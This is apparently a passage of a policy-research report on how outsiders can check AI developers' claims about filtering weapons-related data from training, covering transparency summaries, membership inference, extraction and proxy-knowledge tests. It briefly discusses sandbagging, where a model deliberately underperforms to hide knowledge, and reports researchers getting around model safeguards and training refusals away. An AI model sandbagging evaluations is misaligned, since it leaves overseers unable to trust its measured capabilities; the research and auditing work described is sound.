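| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | 100% |
| Bielik v3 11B, SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | 98.7% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | 92% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | 52% |

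Four of the five providers did reasonably well. Most of those four are small, which weakens the argument that the form is too burdensome. SpeakLeash lost marks partly for sending readers to outside papers instead of describing its public datasets in the summary. Microsoft was asked whether it had trained on public data and replied that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

These grades show how well providers answered the Commission's questions, none of which is about weapons. Only 17 of the 242 metrics concern data processing, and those include respect for copyright opt-outs. Apertus and Bria earned full marks for transparency in that section. A provider can therefore get an A without disclosing anything about a CBRN filter, or an F despite running an excellent one. The method also can't detect a false "no", because the researchers graded only the documents, not the datasets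 behind them. Bria reported that it had trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires few details, and the researchers scored the rest of its summary.

### Who has published by December 2026

In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries, seven months after the duty began. They suspected that companies were taking advantage of the Commission's inability to enforce the duty yet. OpenAI's later timing fits that suspicion. It dated the first version of its GPT-5.5 summary 29 July 2026 and that of its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July, days before enforcement started.

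The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, now tracks new summaries. It had found 39 by 7 August 2026. By 2 December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, of which 64 had been graded. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have each published at least one. The highest grades still go mostly to small European and open-source projects. Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C.

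The Lab also lists 46 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that it believes need a summary but for which it could not find one. Some of these summaries may exist, because the Lab found many others only by accident, on legal or help pages far from the model's documentation. In late August, the AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries.

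For filtering, the most important gap may be gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family from August 2025. OpenAI said at its release that it had filtered some CBRN data out of pretraining, a more specific claim than it makes for Astra. A complete summary would name the main datasets that the filter had to cover, though it would not have to describe the filter itself.

### What providers write about removal

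Readers can learn a lot from a good summary, such as the one for Apertus. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers version 1.5 of the model, released in July 2026 in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In section 3.2, the institute says it removed toxic documents from the text corpora before training, using a classifier built on a multilingual language model. It links to the classifier's public training data and says that most datasets also went through quality filters.

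The process claim is unusually specific about the method. But it concerns toxicity, and classifiers of this kind usually look for abusive, hateful or violent language, so a calmly written paper on nerve-agent production would probably pass. The institute doesn't mention CBRN material in the summary, so it has made no claim about weapons filtering to verify.

The institute gives no recall figure or other estimate of what the filter missed. But it names its datasets and has released most of them, so outsiders can measure this themselves. A sensible place to start is the collection of educational, scientific and technical PDF documents. Someone could search it for specialist terms from weapons research, have experts read a sample of the matches, and estimate how many hazardous documents remain. In July, some of the code for preparing the version 1.5 text was still "soon to come", so nobody could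 have repeated the filtering exactly at that point.

In the summary, the institute ticked "Yes" for both crawlers and synthetic data but left out the follow-up fields, so readers can't tell from the summary which websites it crawled or which models generated the synthetic text. The Lab graded this version B+ for transparency, down from an A for the first.

The institute also used the optional section 3.3 to describe Goldfish loss, a training method in which the model gets no training signal for predicting about one token in fifty. This is meant to stop the model from memorising long passages word for word. The method resembles one variant of Rathi and Radford's token filtering, though the institute skips tokens without regard to subject. The entry shows that a provider can use section 3.3 to describe a technical safeguard in a few sentences.

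Providers of closed models write much less. In its section 3.2 entry for Astra, OpenAI describes measures "intended to avoid or remove" illegal content, which "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (comparing files with a list of known illegal ones). That wording doesn't commit OpenAI to having used any of the four. Anthropic's one-sentence entry for Opus 5 mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" of illegal content. Both companies answered the question the Commission asked, but neither answer indicates whether a weapons filter ran.

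The AI Accountability Lab found that Microsoft also uses "may" when describing its filters for illegal content, and that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, which the Commission names as a priority. If a provider omits this, readers should not expect its summary to disclose filtering of lawful virology content. Google published one summary for broad model families with significant differences in training, which made it hard to tell which models the summary covered.

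### California's question about cleaning

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, addresses filtering more directly. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. The documentation must include twelve items, among them the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. Another item is whether the developer did any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the datasets, and for what intended purpose.

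Unlike section 3.2 of the EU template, the California item is not limited to illegal content. Removing lawful papers on dangerous viruses to keep the model from learning from them is a modification of a dataset. A developer who runs a CBRN filter would therefore report it in California but can leave it out of the EU summary.

The item still requires little detail. The statute calls for a "high-level summary", so developers do not have to give the filtering method, the threshold, the amount removed or the recall. A developer could write that it filtered its data to improve quality and safety, which would be no easier to check than the sentence in xAI's model card. The statute also sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued in federal court at the end of December 2025 to block the law, arguing among other things that it would force the company to give away trade secrets.

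The difference in wording affects what a reader can infer from omissions. If a provider does not mention weapons in its EU summary, that is no evidence either way, because the summary does not require that information. But if a developer's California documentation lists the purposes of its data cleaning in detail and omits weapons, that is weak evidence that it did not filter for them.

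## Testing a model for traces of particular documents

Outsiders can look for evidence in the model as well as in the system cards and training summaries that developers write. A tester can pick a document that the filter should have removed, such as a paper on making a virus more transmissible, and look for signs that the model was trained on it. Clear signs would mean that the filter missed the document or that the developer also used unfiltered data, so they would count against the residue claim or the training claim.

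Testers can measure how well the model predicts a particular document (membership inference), try to make the model reproduce it word for word (extraction), or plant marked text on the web before training and look for the marks in the trained model. These methods need different kinds of access.

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Loss alone | The probability the model gives to each token of the document, from downloaded weights or from an interface that reports it |
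| Loss against a reference | The same probabilities, plus a similar model that did not train on the document |
| Loss against many references | The same probabilities, plus the data and computing power to train dozens or hundreds of similar models |
| Extraction | The model's text output |
| Planted text | A chance to publish text before the developer collects its data, then the model's probabilities or, for some markers, only its text output |

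### Comparing the model's loss with a reference

Training raises the probability a model gives to the text it trains on, so a model tends to predict a document slightly better after training on it. Testers measure this with the loss, the average of −ln p over the document's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token given the tokens before it. A lower loss means a better prediction.

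A low loss alone is weak evidence that a model trained on a document, because some texts are easy to predict. A model may have a lower loss on a standard legal notice it has never seen than on a poem it trained on. The tester therefore also computes the loss of a reference model, which should be as similar as possible to the tested model but must not have trained on the document. If the reference model has a loss of 2.15 and the tested model 2.05, the difference is 0.10. The tester calls the document a "member" of the training data if the difference is above a chosen threshold.

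A single reference model does not show how much the loss varies between training runs. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which compares how likely the observed result is if the model trained on the document with how likely it is if the model did not. To estimate these likelihoods, the tester trains many reference models on different subsets of the data.

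Researchers report the accuracy of these tests in two ways. The AUC is the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The catch rate is the share of members that the test flags at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). Carlini and colleagues argued for reporting the catch rate at very low false-positive rates, where most earlier tests did badly. The catch rate is more useful to anyone accusing a developer.

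### Early successes and the date problem

Several early tests on language models seemed to work well. WikiMIA, a 2023 benchmark, treats Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events after the start of 2023 as non-members. The best published attack caught 43.2% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) got better results without using a language model's predictions. One method called a text a member if the latest date in it was before 2023, which caught 52.3% of the members. A simple classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%. Methods like these beat the best published attacks on eight benchmarks, so high scores on those benchmarks are not evidence that an attack detects whether a model was trained on a text.

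Narrowing the time gap does not fully solve the problem. Das and colleagues compared arXiv papers from February and March 2023 and found that the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term from a conference template, because of events that month. Their word-based method still narrowly beat the best attack, though both identified under 3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

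The same flaw affects the evaluation of some tests that need only text output. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents a method called N-Gram Coverage, which scores the overlap between the model's wording and the document's. Part of its evaluation uses WikiMIA and an updated version, which the paper acknowledges probably has the same date problem.

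### Stronger tests on fairer data

These findings left open whether the attacks were weak or the models kept too little evidence. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this by running LiRA on a much larger scale than before. They trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They chose members and non-members at random from the same web corpus, so the two groups did not differ by date.

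For models trained in the usual way, with a single pass over an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It rose above 0.7 only under unusual conditions, such as ten passes over the same data, which gave 0.797. Even among the 1,000 documents that scored highest for one model, 287 were not in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing.

Two teams published further tests in October 2026, both using OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which releases its training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on text quality, date and vocabulary where possible. It also removed non-members that shared many long word sequences with the training data. A word-count classifier then did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. The best of 18 attacks reached an AUC of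 0.68 overall, and on pretraining data the best of the 15 attacks that need no labelled examples reached 0.61. Without the matching, the AUC of individual attacks changed by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, a later stage that used selected text, with the same data in the same order as AI2. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert. Their reference was AI2's original model, which had not trained on either document in any pair. Outsiders never have a reference this good for a commercial model.

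For the 4,832 pairs of new documents in which the researchers inserted one document a single time, training made each token about 2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But the gains varied so much that the test identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. No attack without a reference identified more than 1.6%.

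Detection depended heavily on the type of document and on repetition. With a separate threshold for each type, the test caught 52% of short question-and-answer posts but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. Scientific papers are among the main things a weapons filter should remove, so testers will often have to detect the harder type. Among arXiv papers, the catch rate was about 6% after one exposure, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the researchers had only about 100 pairs for each of the higher counts.

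Traces also fade as training continues. Documents inserted near the start of the run kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. Banaei and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining that preceded this run, and traces of a document from early in that stage would have had far longer to fade. Further training to turn the model into an assistant preserved 89% of the average effect, so it is not a reliable way to hide the traces.

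### Why a positive result may not prove membership

A tester who accuses a developer of training on a document has to show that the test rarely flags documents the developer left out. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is impossible for commercial models. Measuring this false-positive rate directly would mean retraining the model many times without the document and counting how often the test still flagged it. Outsiders lack the data, training recipe and money to do this.

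Testers have tried three substitutes, and the researchers reject them all:

- Newer documents. Documents from after the model's cutoff date are certain non-members, but they differ from older ones in topic and wording, as WikiMIA showed.
- Documents from just before and after the cutoff. These look more alike, but the developer may have collected the source long before the cutoff, in which case neither group is in the training data. The method also reveals nothing about older documents.
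- Unpublished alternatives, such as drafts. Publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked "Harry Potter" at random from a list of names. A model that had never trained on the books would still find that name more likely than the alternatives, because it had trained on pages about them.

The third problem is serious for filtering claims because a paper on a toxin may lead to reviews, news stories and follow-up studies, many of which may be harmless enough for a filter to keep. A model trained on them would predict the original paper better than expected even if the filter had removed it. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often flagged non-members that closely resembled a member. They describe a case in which an accused party uses such errors to discredit an auditor.

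Banaei and colleagues found that inserting some arXiv papers into a model's training data raised its scores on other arXiv papers it had never seen. Scores on the inserted papers rose further, but this extra gain was smaller than the gain on unseen papers. When the researchers compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with question-and-answer posts instead of similar papers, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

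Their experiment also partly answers Zhang and colleagues. With random assignment and a close reference model, researchers can measure the false-positive rate. They don't need an exact copy of the model, since a reference trained on the same data in a different order had an AUC of 0.745, compared with 0.767 for the ideal reference. But training such a reference requires the developer's data, and anyone who has that data can search it for the document instead.

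Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose a method in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* that they say guarantees a limit on the expected share of flagged documents that were not in the training data (non-members). They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on distributions that are usually unknown. Banaei and colleagues used a standard procedure to limit the same share to 5%, and note that the procedure relies on assumptions about the non-members used for calibration. Their basic test then identified no members, even when half the candidates were members.

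The argument is strongest against treating a test result as proof. A regulator might reasonably ask a developer for its data records on weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept membership inference for selecting candidates for a check that takes more resources.

### Extraction and planted text

Zhang and colleagues consider extraction sound because a model is extremely unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1.

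A famous novel is easier to extract than most documents because copies and quotations are common online. Even among the 11 copyrighted books in the study, most experiments recovered 10% or less. Ordinary web text is harder still to extract. Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of the 713 training examples that their strongest test had correctly identified. They estimated that even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Failing to extract a weapons paper is therefore almost no evidence that the filter removed it.

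If extraction succeeds, it does not matter much whether the model learned the passage from the original paper or from a copy on another website, because a filter that works by content should have removed both. The tester needs to turn off any search tool, since the model could otherwise find the passage online. Extracting weapons material creates a hazardous text that the tester must keep secret.

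A tester who plants text can calculate the test's false-positive rate. Before the developer collects its data, the tester picks one random string from a large set of equally likely strings and publishes it on a web page. After training, the tester ranks every string in the set by the model's loss, from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the page, the published string is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so in a set of 1,000 strings it has a 1% chance of being in the top 10. If the tester counts a rank in the top k of N strings as a positive, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. This holds only if the string does not affect anything else the developer collects, so the string should be meaningless to human readers.

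A model may not learn a planted string well enough for a test to detect it. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted invented sentences into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. Their test for the sentences reached an AUC of 0.75, but only with longer sequences repeated many times. Developers often delete repeated text, which could remove such traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions instead of exact copies. Another option is a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice. Zhang and colleagues report that testers can detect a watermark in the model's output with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text carries it. However, 5% of a web-sized corpus is still a vast amount of text for an outsider to plant.

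A tester could check a filter by planting two sets of marked, harmless pages, one of which also contains terms that a weapons blocklist would match. If the model showed traces of the plain pages but not of the others, that would be some evidence that a filter ran. It would not show that the filter catches real weapons material, and a good classifier might keep both sets because the pages are harmless. The tester would also have to plant the pages before the training data was collected, so the method would not work for existing models.

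### What a result is worth

A test result changes the odds that a document was in the training data. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability for a document in the data (a member) to its probability for a non-member. If a test catches 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, a positive result multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. A negative result barely changes them, because it multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96. If the chance of membership was 50% before the test, it is 83% after a positive result and 49% after a negative one.

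The other rows below use the catch rates from Banaei and colleagues.

| Test | Members caught at 1% false positives | Effect of a positive on the odds | Effect of a negative on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack without a reference, one exposure | 1.6% | × 1.6 | × 0.99 |
| Ideal reference, one exposure | 3.8% | × 3.8 | × 0.97 |
| Worked example | 5% | × 5 | × 0.96 |
| Ideal reference, arXiv papers with eight exposures | 79% | × 79 | × 0.21 |

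A negative result is informative only in the last row, where the document appeared many times. All the figures assume that the actual false-positive rate is 1%. If the rate in the worked example were 5%, a positive result would not change the odds.

Testing more documents one by one makes false positives more likely. Suppose a filter has 95% recall and a tester checks 100 hazardous documents, five of which are still in the training data. The test in the worked example would produce, on average, 0.25 true positives and 0.95 false positives, so about four in five positives would be false. If the filter had removed all 100 documents, the tester would still have a 63% chance of at least one false positive.

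Combining evidence from a whole collection works better. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one document from each pair, at a 5% significance level. With AI2's public checkpoint from before the stage as the reference, the tester would need 87 pairs. An outsider could use such a test to check whether a developer had filtered at all, but would need comparable hazardous documents that the model had certainly not trained on, so the date problem returns unless someone has kept suitable papers unpublished.

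Even with good comparison documents, the test could not measure what a working filter had missed. The number of pairs required grows with the inverse square of the average effect. If the filter removes half the collection, the average effect halves and the tester needs about 50 pairs instead of 13. If it removes 95%, the effect falls to a twentieth and the tester needs about 5,000 pairs, assuming the variation between pairs stays the same. An outsider might therefore catch a developer that never ran its filter, but could not distinguish 95% recall from 99% with a realistic number of documents.

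Whether a positive result refutes a developer's claim also depends on how strong and specific the claim is. Extracting one long passage of a nerve-agent manual from the model would disprove a claim that no such manuals remained in the training data, but it would be consistent with a claim that the filter caught 95% of them. It would not contradict the vague statements in most system cards.

Finding no trace of a document gives little support even to a precise claim that the developer filtered it out. The document may have left a trace too faint to detect, or the developer may never have collected it. The model may also have learned the same facts from other documents, and a tester can find that out only by testing the model's knowledge directly.

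## Testing what a model knows

A tester can question the model about the filtered subject instead of looking for traces of particular documents. If the filter worked and no other source supplied the same facts, the model should score near chance on that subject and still do well on unrelated ones. This directly tests the effect claim, but it gives only indirect evidence for the process, residue and training claims, because a model can score low even if nothing was filtered, or high even if the filter was applied.

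### Questions that stand in for weapons knowledge

Testers ask about harmless proxy knowledge because a test made up of real weapons questions would itself be hazardous. The most widely used public set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Its biology part has 1,273 questions, written by subject experts, on topics such as viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells). Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

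O'Brien and colleagues stress that WMDP measures factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. This limits what a high score shows about safety, but it makes WMDP suitable for testing claims about filtering, because a filter removes facts.

The multiple-choice format inflates scores. Always picking the longest answer gives 46% on the biology questions, and three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. For the "robust" version, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868.

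For the cloze version, the tester shows the model only the question and measures the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. Because the options are never shown together, the model cannot rule any out by comparison. Excluding questions that don't work in this format, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option, leaves 1,076.

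These changes lower the scores of ordinary models too. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 72.4% on the full set and 46.3% on the cloze version. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score in the same format.

### Two experiments with an unfiltered twin

*Deep Ignorance* compared filtered models with one of the same size trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. The strong filter used only a keyword blocklist. The weak filter used the same blocklist on the main corpus, but in the final stage of pretraining it added a classifier that let some of the flagged documents through.

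| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The filtered models score near chance only on the cloze test. A model that guesses on 1,076 questions will score between about 22.4% and 27.6% in 95% of tests, and both filtered models' cloze scores fall in that range. On the robust questions, they score 9 to 10 points above chance. Some of that gap may come from knowledge and some from shortcuts that the three option-only models did not find.

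The strong-filter model scored 39.9% on the full set, less than it would have scored by always picking the longest answer, so the score alone doesn't show that the filter failed.

The filtered models kept their general ability. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weak-filter model 44.8% and the strong-filter model 43.2%. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filters had simply removed exam-style text and left the models unfamiliar with the format. They gave the unfiltered and weak-filter models about 99,000 extra multiple-choice examples. Both gained about 2 points on the robust questions, and a gap of almost 10 points remained between them.

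In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues also compared filtered models with matching unfiltered ones. The 2.9-point drop described earlier, or 33% relative to chance, was on WMDP. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant drop in general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose, code or mathematics. Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most when the filter was too aggressive, so those subjects are a sensible place to start testing for side effects.

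The unfiltered model's score of 33.7% is more useful to an outsider than the size of the drop, because a tester who hadn't seen the filtered model's score could easily have mistaken 33.7% for the result of filtering.

For *Deep Ignorance*, the same relative measure gives quite different results depending on the question format. On the robust questions, the filters removed 47% and 51% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. On the cloze questions, the weak filter removed 84% of that lead and the strong filter removed all of it. A developer who reports a single percentage can choose the format that makes its filter look best.

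Both teams also drew on WMDP, the benchmark they used for the final test, when building or choosing their filters. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* came from a collection of papers that includes some of those behind the WMDP questions. Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers on documents that a model had written in answer to WMDP questions. Either filter may work less well on hazardous topics that WMDP leaves out, so an outside tester should use questions the developer has not seen.

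### Low scores without a filter

A low score is what an effective filter would produce, but it has at least five other possible causes.

| Cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines to answer, and scores higher once testers remove the refusals |
| Unlearning, or later training that suppresses knowledge | The score rises quickly after a little further training |
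| A weak model | The model also does badly in ordinary biology and other subjects |
| Deliberate underperformance | The base model does better, or the score falls well below chance |
| Poor elicitation | The score changes a lot with the prompt, the examples or the format |

A model that refuses to answer questions can still know a great deal. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss a biological-risk test with written answers. The released model scored zero because it refused to comply. After OpenAI's researchers trained the refusals away and trained the model further on biology, it beat the approximate expert score of 20%.

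A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about, so refusals aren't evidence that its pretraining data was unfiltered. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering others. The model whose pretraining data had medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one.

The most useful way to tell these causes apart is to compare the released model with its base model, the model at the end of pretraining, before any training in how to respond to users. If the base model scores high and the released one low, later training suppressed the knowledge. If both score low, the cause is probably the pretraining data or the size of the model. The comparison relies on the developer's word that the base model is unaltered, since a developer could run an unlearning method on it before release. *Deep Ignorance*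 provides filtered and unfiltered checkpoints from before the final stage of pretraining, so outsiders can follow the scores from one stage to the next.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is when a model gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. A developer could train a model to do this, or the behaviour could emerge during training. A score of 10% on a four-option test is a warning sign, because a model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently. A model that underperforms more carefully would score about 25%, the score expected from guessing, as would a model trained on filtered data.

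Multiple-choice questions can also miss knowledge that appears in written answers. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. On open-ended questions from the public, models trained with individual medical tokens filtered out gave correct answers about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Filtering out whole documents, as most published weapons filters do, had a noticeably smaller effect. A tester who used only the exams would have overestimated how well document filtering worked.

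### High scores despite a filter

A filtered model may score high because the filter missed relevant documents. It may also work out hazardous facts from permitted science, since a model that knows ordinary virology well can answer many questions about dangerous viruses. Later training can add the knowledge back, for instance through fine-tuning data or text from an older model. A model may also have learned some of the WMDP benchmark's answers from web pages that reproduce them, because the benchmark has been public since March 2024.

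Scores from successive checkpoints can show at which stage of training the model acquired the knowledge. If the score jumps after fine-tuning, the developer's pretraining filter may have worked as described. It is harder to tell whether the model learned the knowledge from documents the filter missed or inferred it from other data. The developer could train another model with a stricter filter and see whether the score falls. Outsiders can only look for signs of a specific document, using the methods in the previous section.

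A search tool can also raise the score without any change in the model, since filtered models can use a passage in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. They then added circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract, but no version withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

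A tester should switch off search to test the effect claim, and switch it back on to judge how much the product could help. If a model scores high with search off, the strict effect claim is false, whatever the cause.

### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Unlearning and filtering can produce the same low score, but an unlearned model usually still has the knowledge in its weights, so a little further training brings it back. A filtered model has to learn the subject almost from the beginning. In controlled fine-tuning, a tester trains both kinds of model on the same text and measures their scores along the way.

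Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps (updates of the weights) of further training meant to undo them. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training on about 300 million tokens of specialist biology text. They resisted every tampering attack better than the models with later safeguards did, except one that altered the model's internal signals during multiple-choice questions.

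Training a model on unrelated text is a good first test because the tester does not need to collect or handle hazardous material. In the Wikipedia training mentioned earlier, O'Brien and colleagues found that models relying on circuit breaking alone quickly regained their biothreat scores, unlike the filtered models.

The gap between filtering and unlearning may be smaller for some filters. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model filtered by removing medical tokens needed 13 times as much text as an unlearned model, but one filtered by removing whole documents needed only 1.5 times as much. The shapes of the curves differed more clearly. The unlearned model started out worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones but improved steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved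 gradually.

These figures also come from small models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute, but notes that the most relevant scaling study stops at 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford found that, at that size, document filtering slowed the learning of medicine about 30-fold and token removal slowed it more than 7,000-fold, and that both effects grew with scale. Relative to their pretraining compute, larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover the subject. Neither trend is certain to continue unchanged in commercial models.

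Any capable model will learn a subject if someone trains it for long enough. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 training steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 can almost certainly run more. They think good training text may be the real obstacle, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. A tester therefore needs a reference model to interpret how quickly a model learns the subject. If there is no otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, the best substitute is another open model of similar size and general ability, though it will differ in many other ways.

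The method works better for facts than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues examined models of 1.7 billion parameters that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered models, and a few examples in the prompt pushed them into harmful answers much more easily. The researchers suspect that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not a general willingness to comply. Results on biology are therefore poor evidence for a claim about "harmful content" in general.

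### A worked example

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a tester sees a 50% chance that a developer filtered its data effectively. The tester also estimates that the probability of a near-chance score is 0.8 if the developer filtered effectively and 0.2 if it did not. A near-chance score then multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2, raising them from 1:1 to 4:1, which is an 80% probability that the developer filtered effectively.

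The same calculation is easier to follow with 200 imaginary models, half of them filtered. Of the 100 filtered models, 80 score near chance, as do 20 of the 100 unfiltered ones. So 80 of the 100 models that score near chance are filtered.

The result is sensitive to both estimates. If the tester starts with a 20% chance that the developer filtered, the same score raises that chance only to 50%. If the model is small, or the developer often uses unlearning, the probability of a near-chance score without a filter might be 0.6 instead of 0.2. A tester who started at 50% would then end at 57%.

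Training the models on unrelated text and retesting them adds more than a second set of questions on the same subject, since unlearned and weak models would do badly on those questions too. Suppose that, of the 20 unfiltered models with near-chance scores, 15 had undergone unlearning and 5 are weak. After all 100 low scorers are trained on unrelated text, 76 of the 80 filtered models still score near chance, along with 1 unlearned model and all 5 weak ones. The probability that a model still scoring near chance was filtered is therefore 76 out of 82, or about 93%. Tests of general ability would then pick out most of the weak models.

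"Filtered" in this example means filtered well enough to matter. A tester cannot learn much about a filter's recall from the score. In the final stage of pretraining, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly twice as many documents as the weak one, yet the two models scored within 2.5 points of each other on both stricter formats. The strong-filter model did better on the robust questions and worse on the cloze questions, so a tester could not use these scores to rank the filters.

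### What testers cannot do through an API

Most leading commercial models are available only through a programming interface (API), so the tester cannot access the base model or retrain the weights. If a developer offers fine-tuning as a service, the developer still decides which training data to accept. The cloze format requires the probability of each answer, which many APIs don't return.

The tester also measures the whole service, not just the model. As Rathi and Radford note, developers who keep the weights to themselves can add classifiers that check requests and answers. A tester who marks a blocked answer wrong may mistake the block for ignorance. The service may also add hidden instructions or search results, and the developer may change the model between rounds of tests.

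With only API access, a tester can still ask questions in many forms, count refusals separately, and compare hazardous subjects with neighbouring ones. High scores with search switched off still disprove a strict effect claim. Low scores are much harder to interpret, because the tester can't make the comparisons that would distinguish filtering from unlearning and sandbagging. In the worked example, the tester would have to stop at the first step and would have less reason to believe the 0.2.

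A developer can fill some of the gaps by giving an outside group the base model, a version without refusals, or permission to fine-tune under supervision. Other outsiders would then rely on that group's account and on the developer having supplied the right model.

### What OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss shows

OpenAI went further than most developers before it released gpt-oss. It stated that it had filtered the model's training data, and it also tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests, use a web browser, and solve biology problems.

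The fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 on three of four internal biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model, when both had a browser. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level OpenAI uses for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

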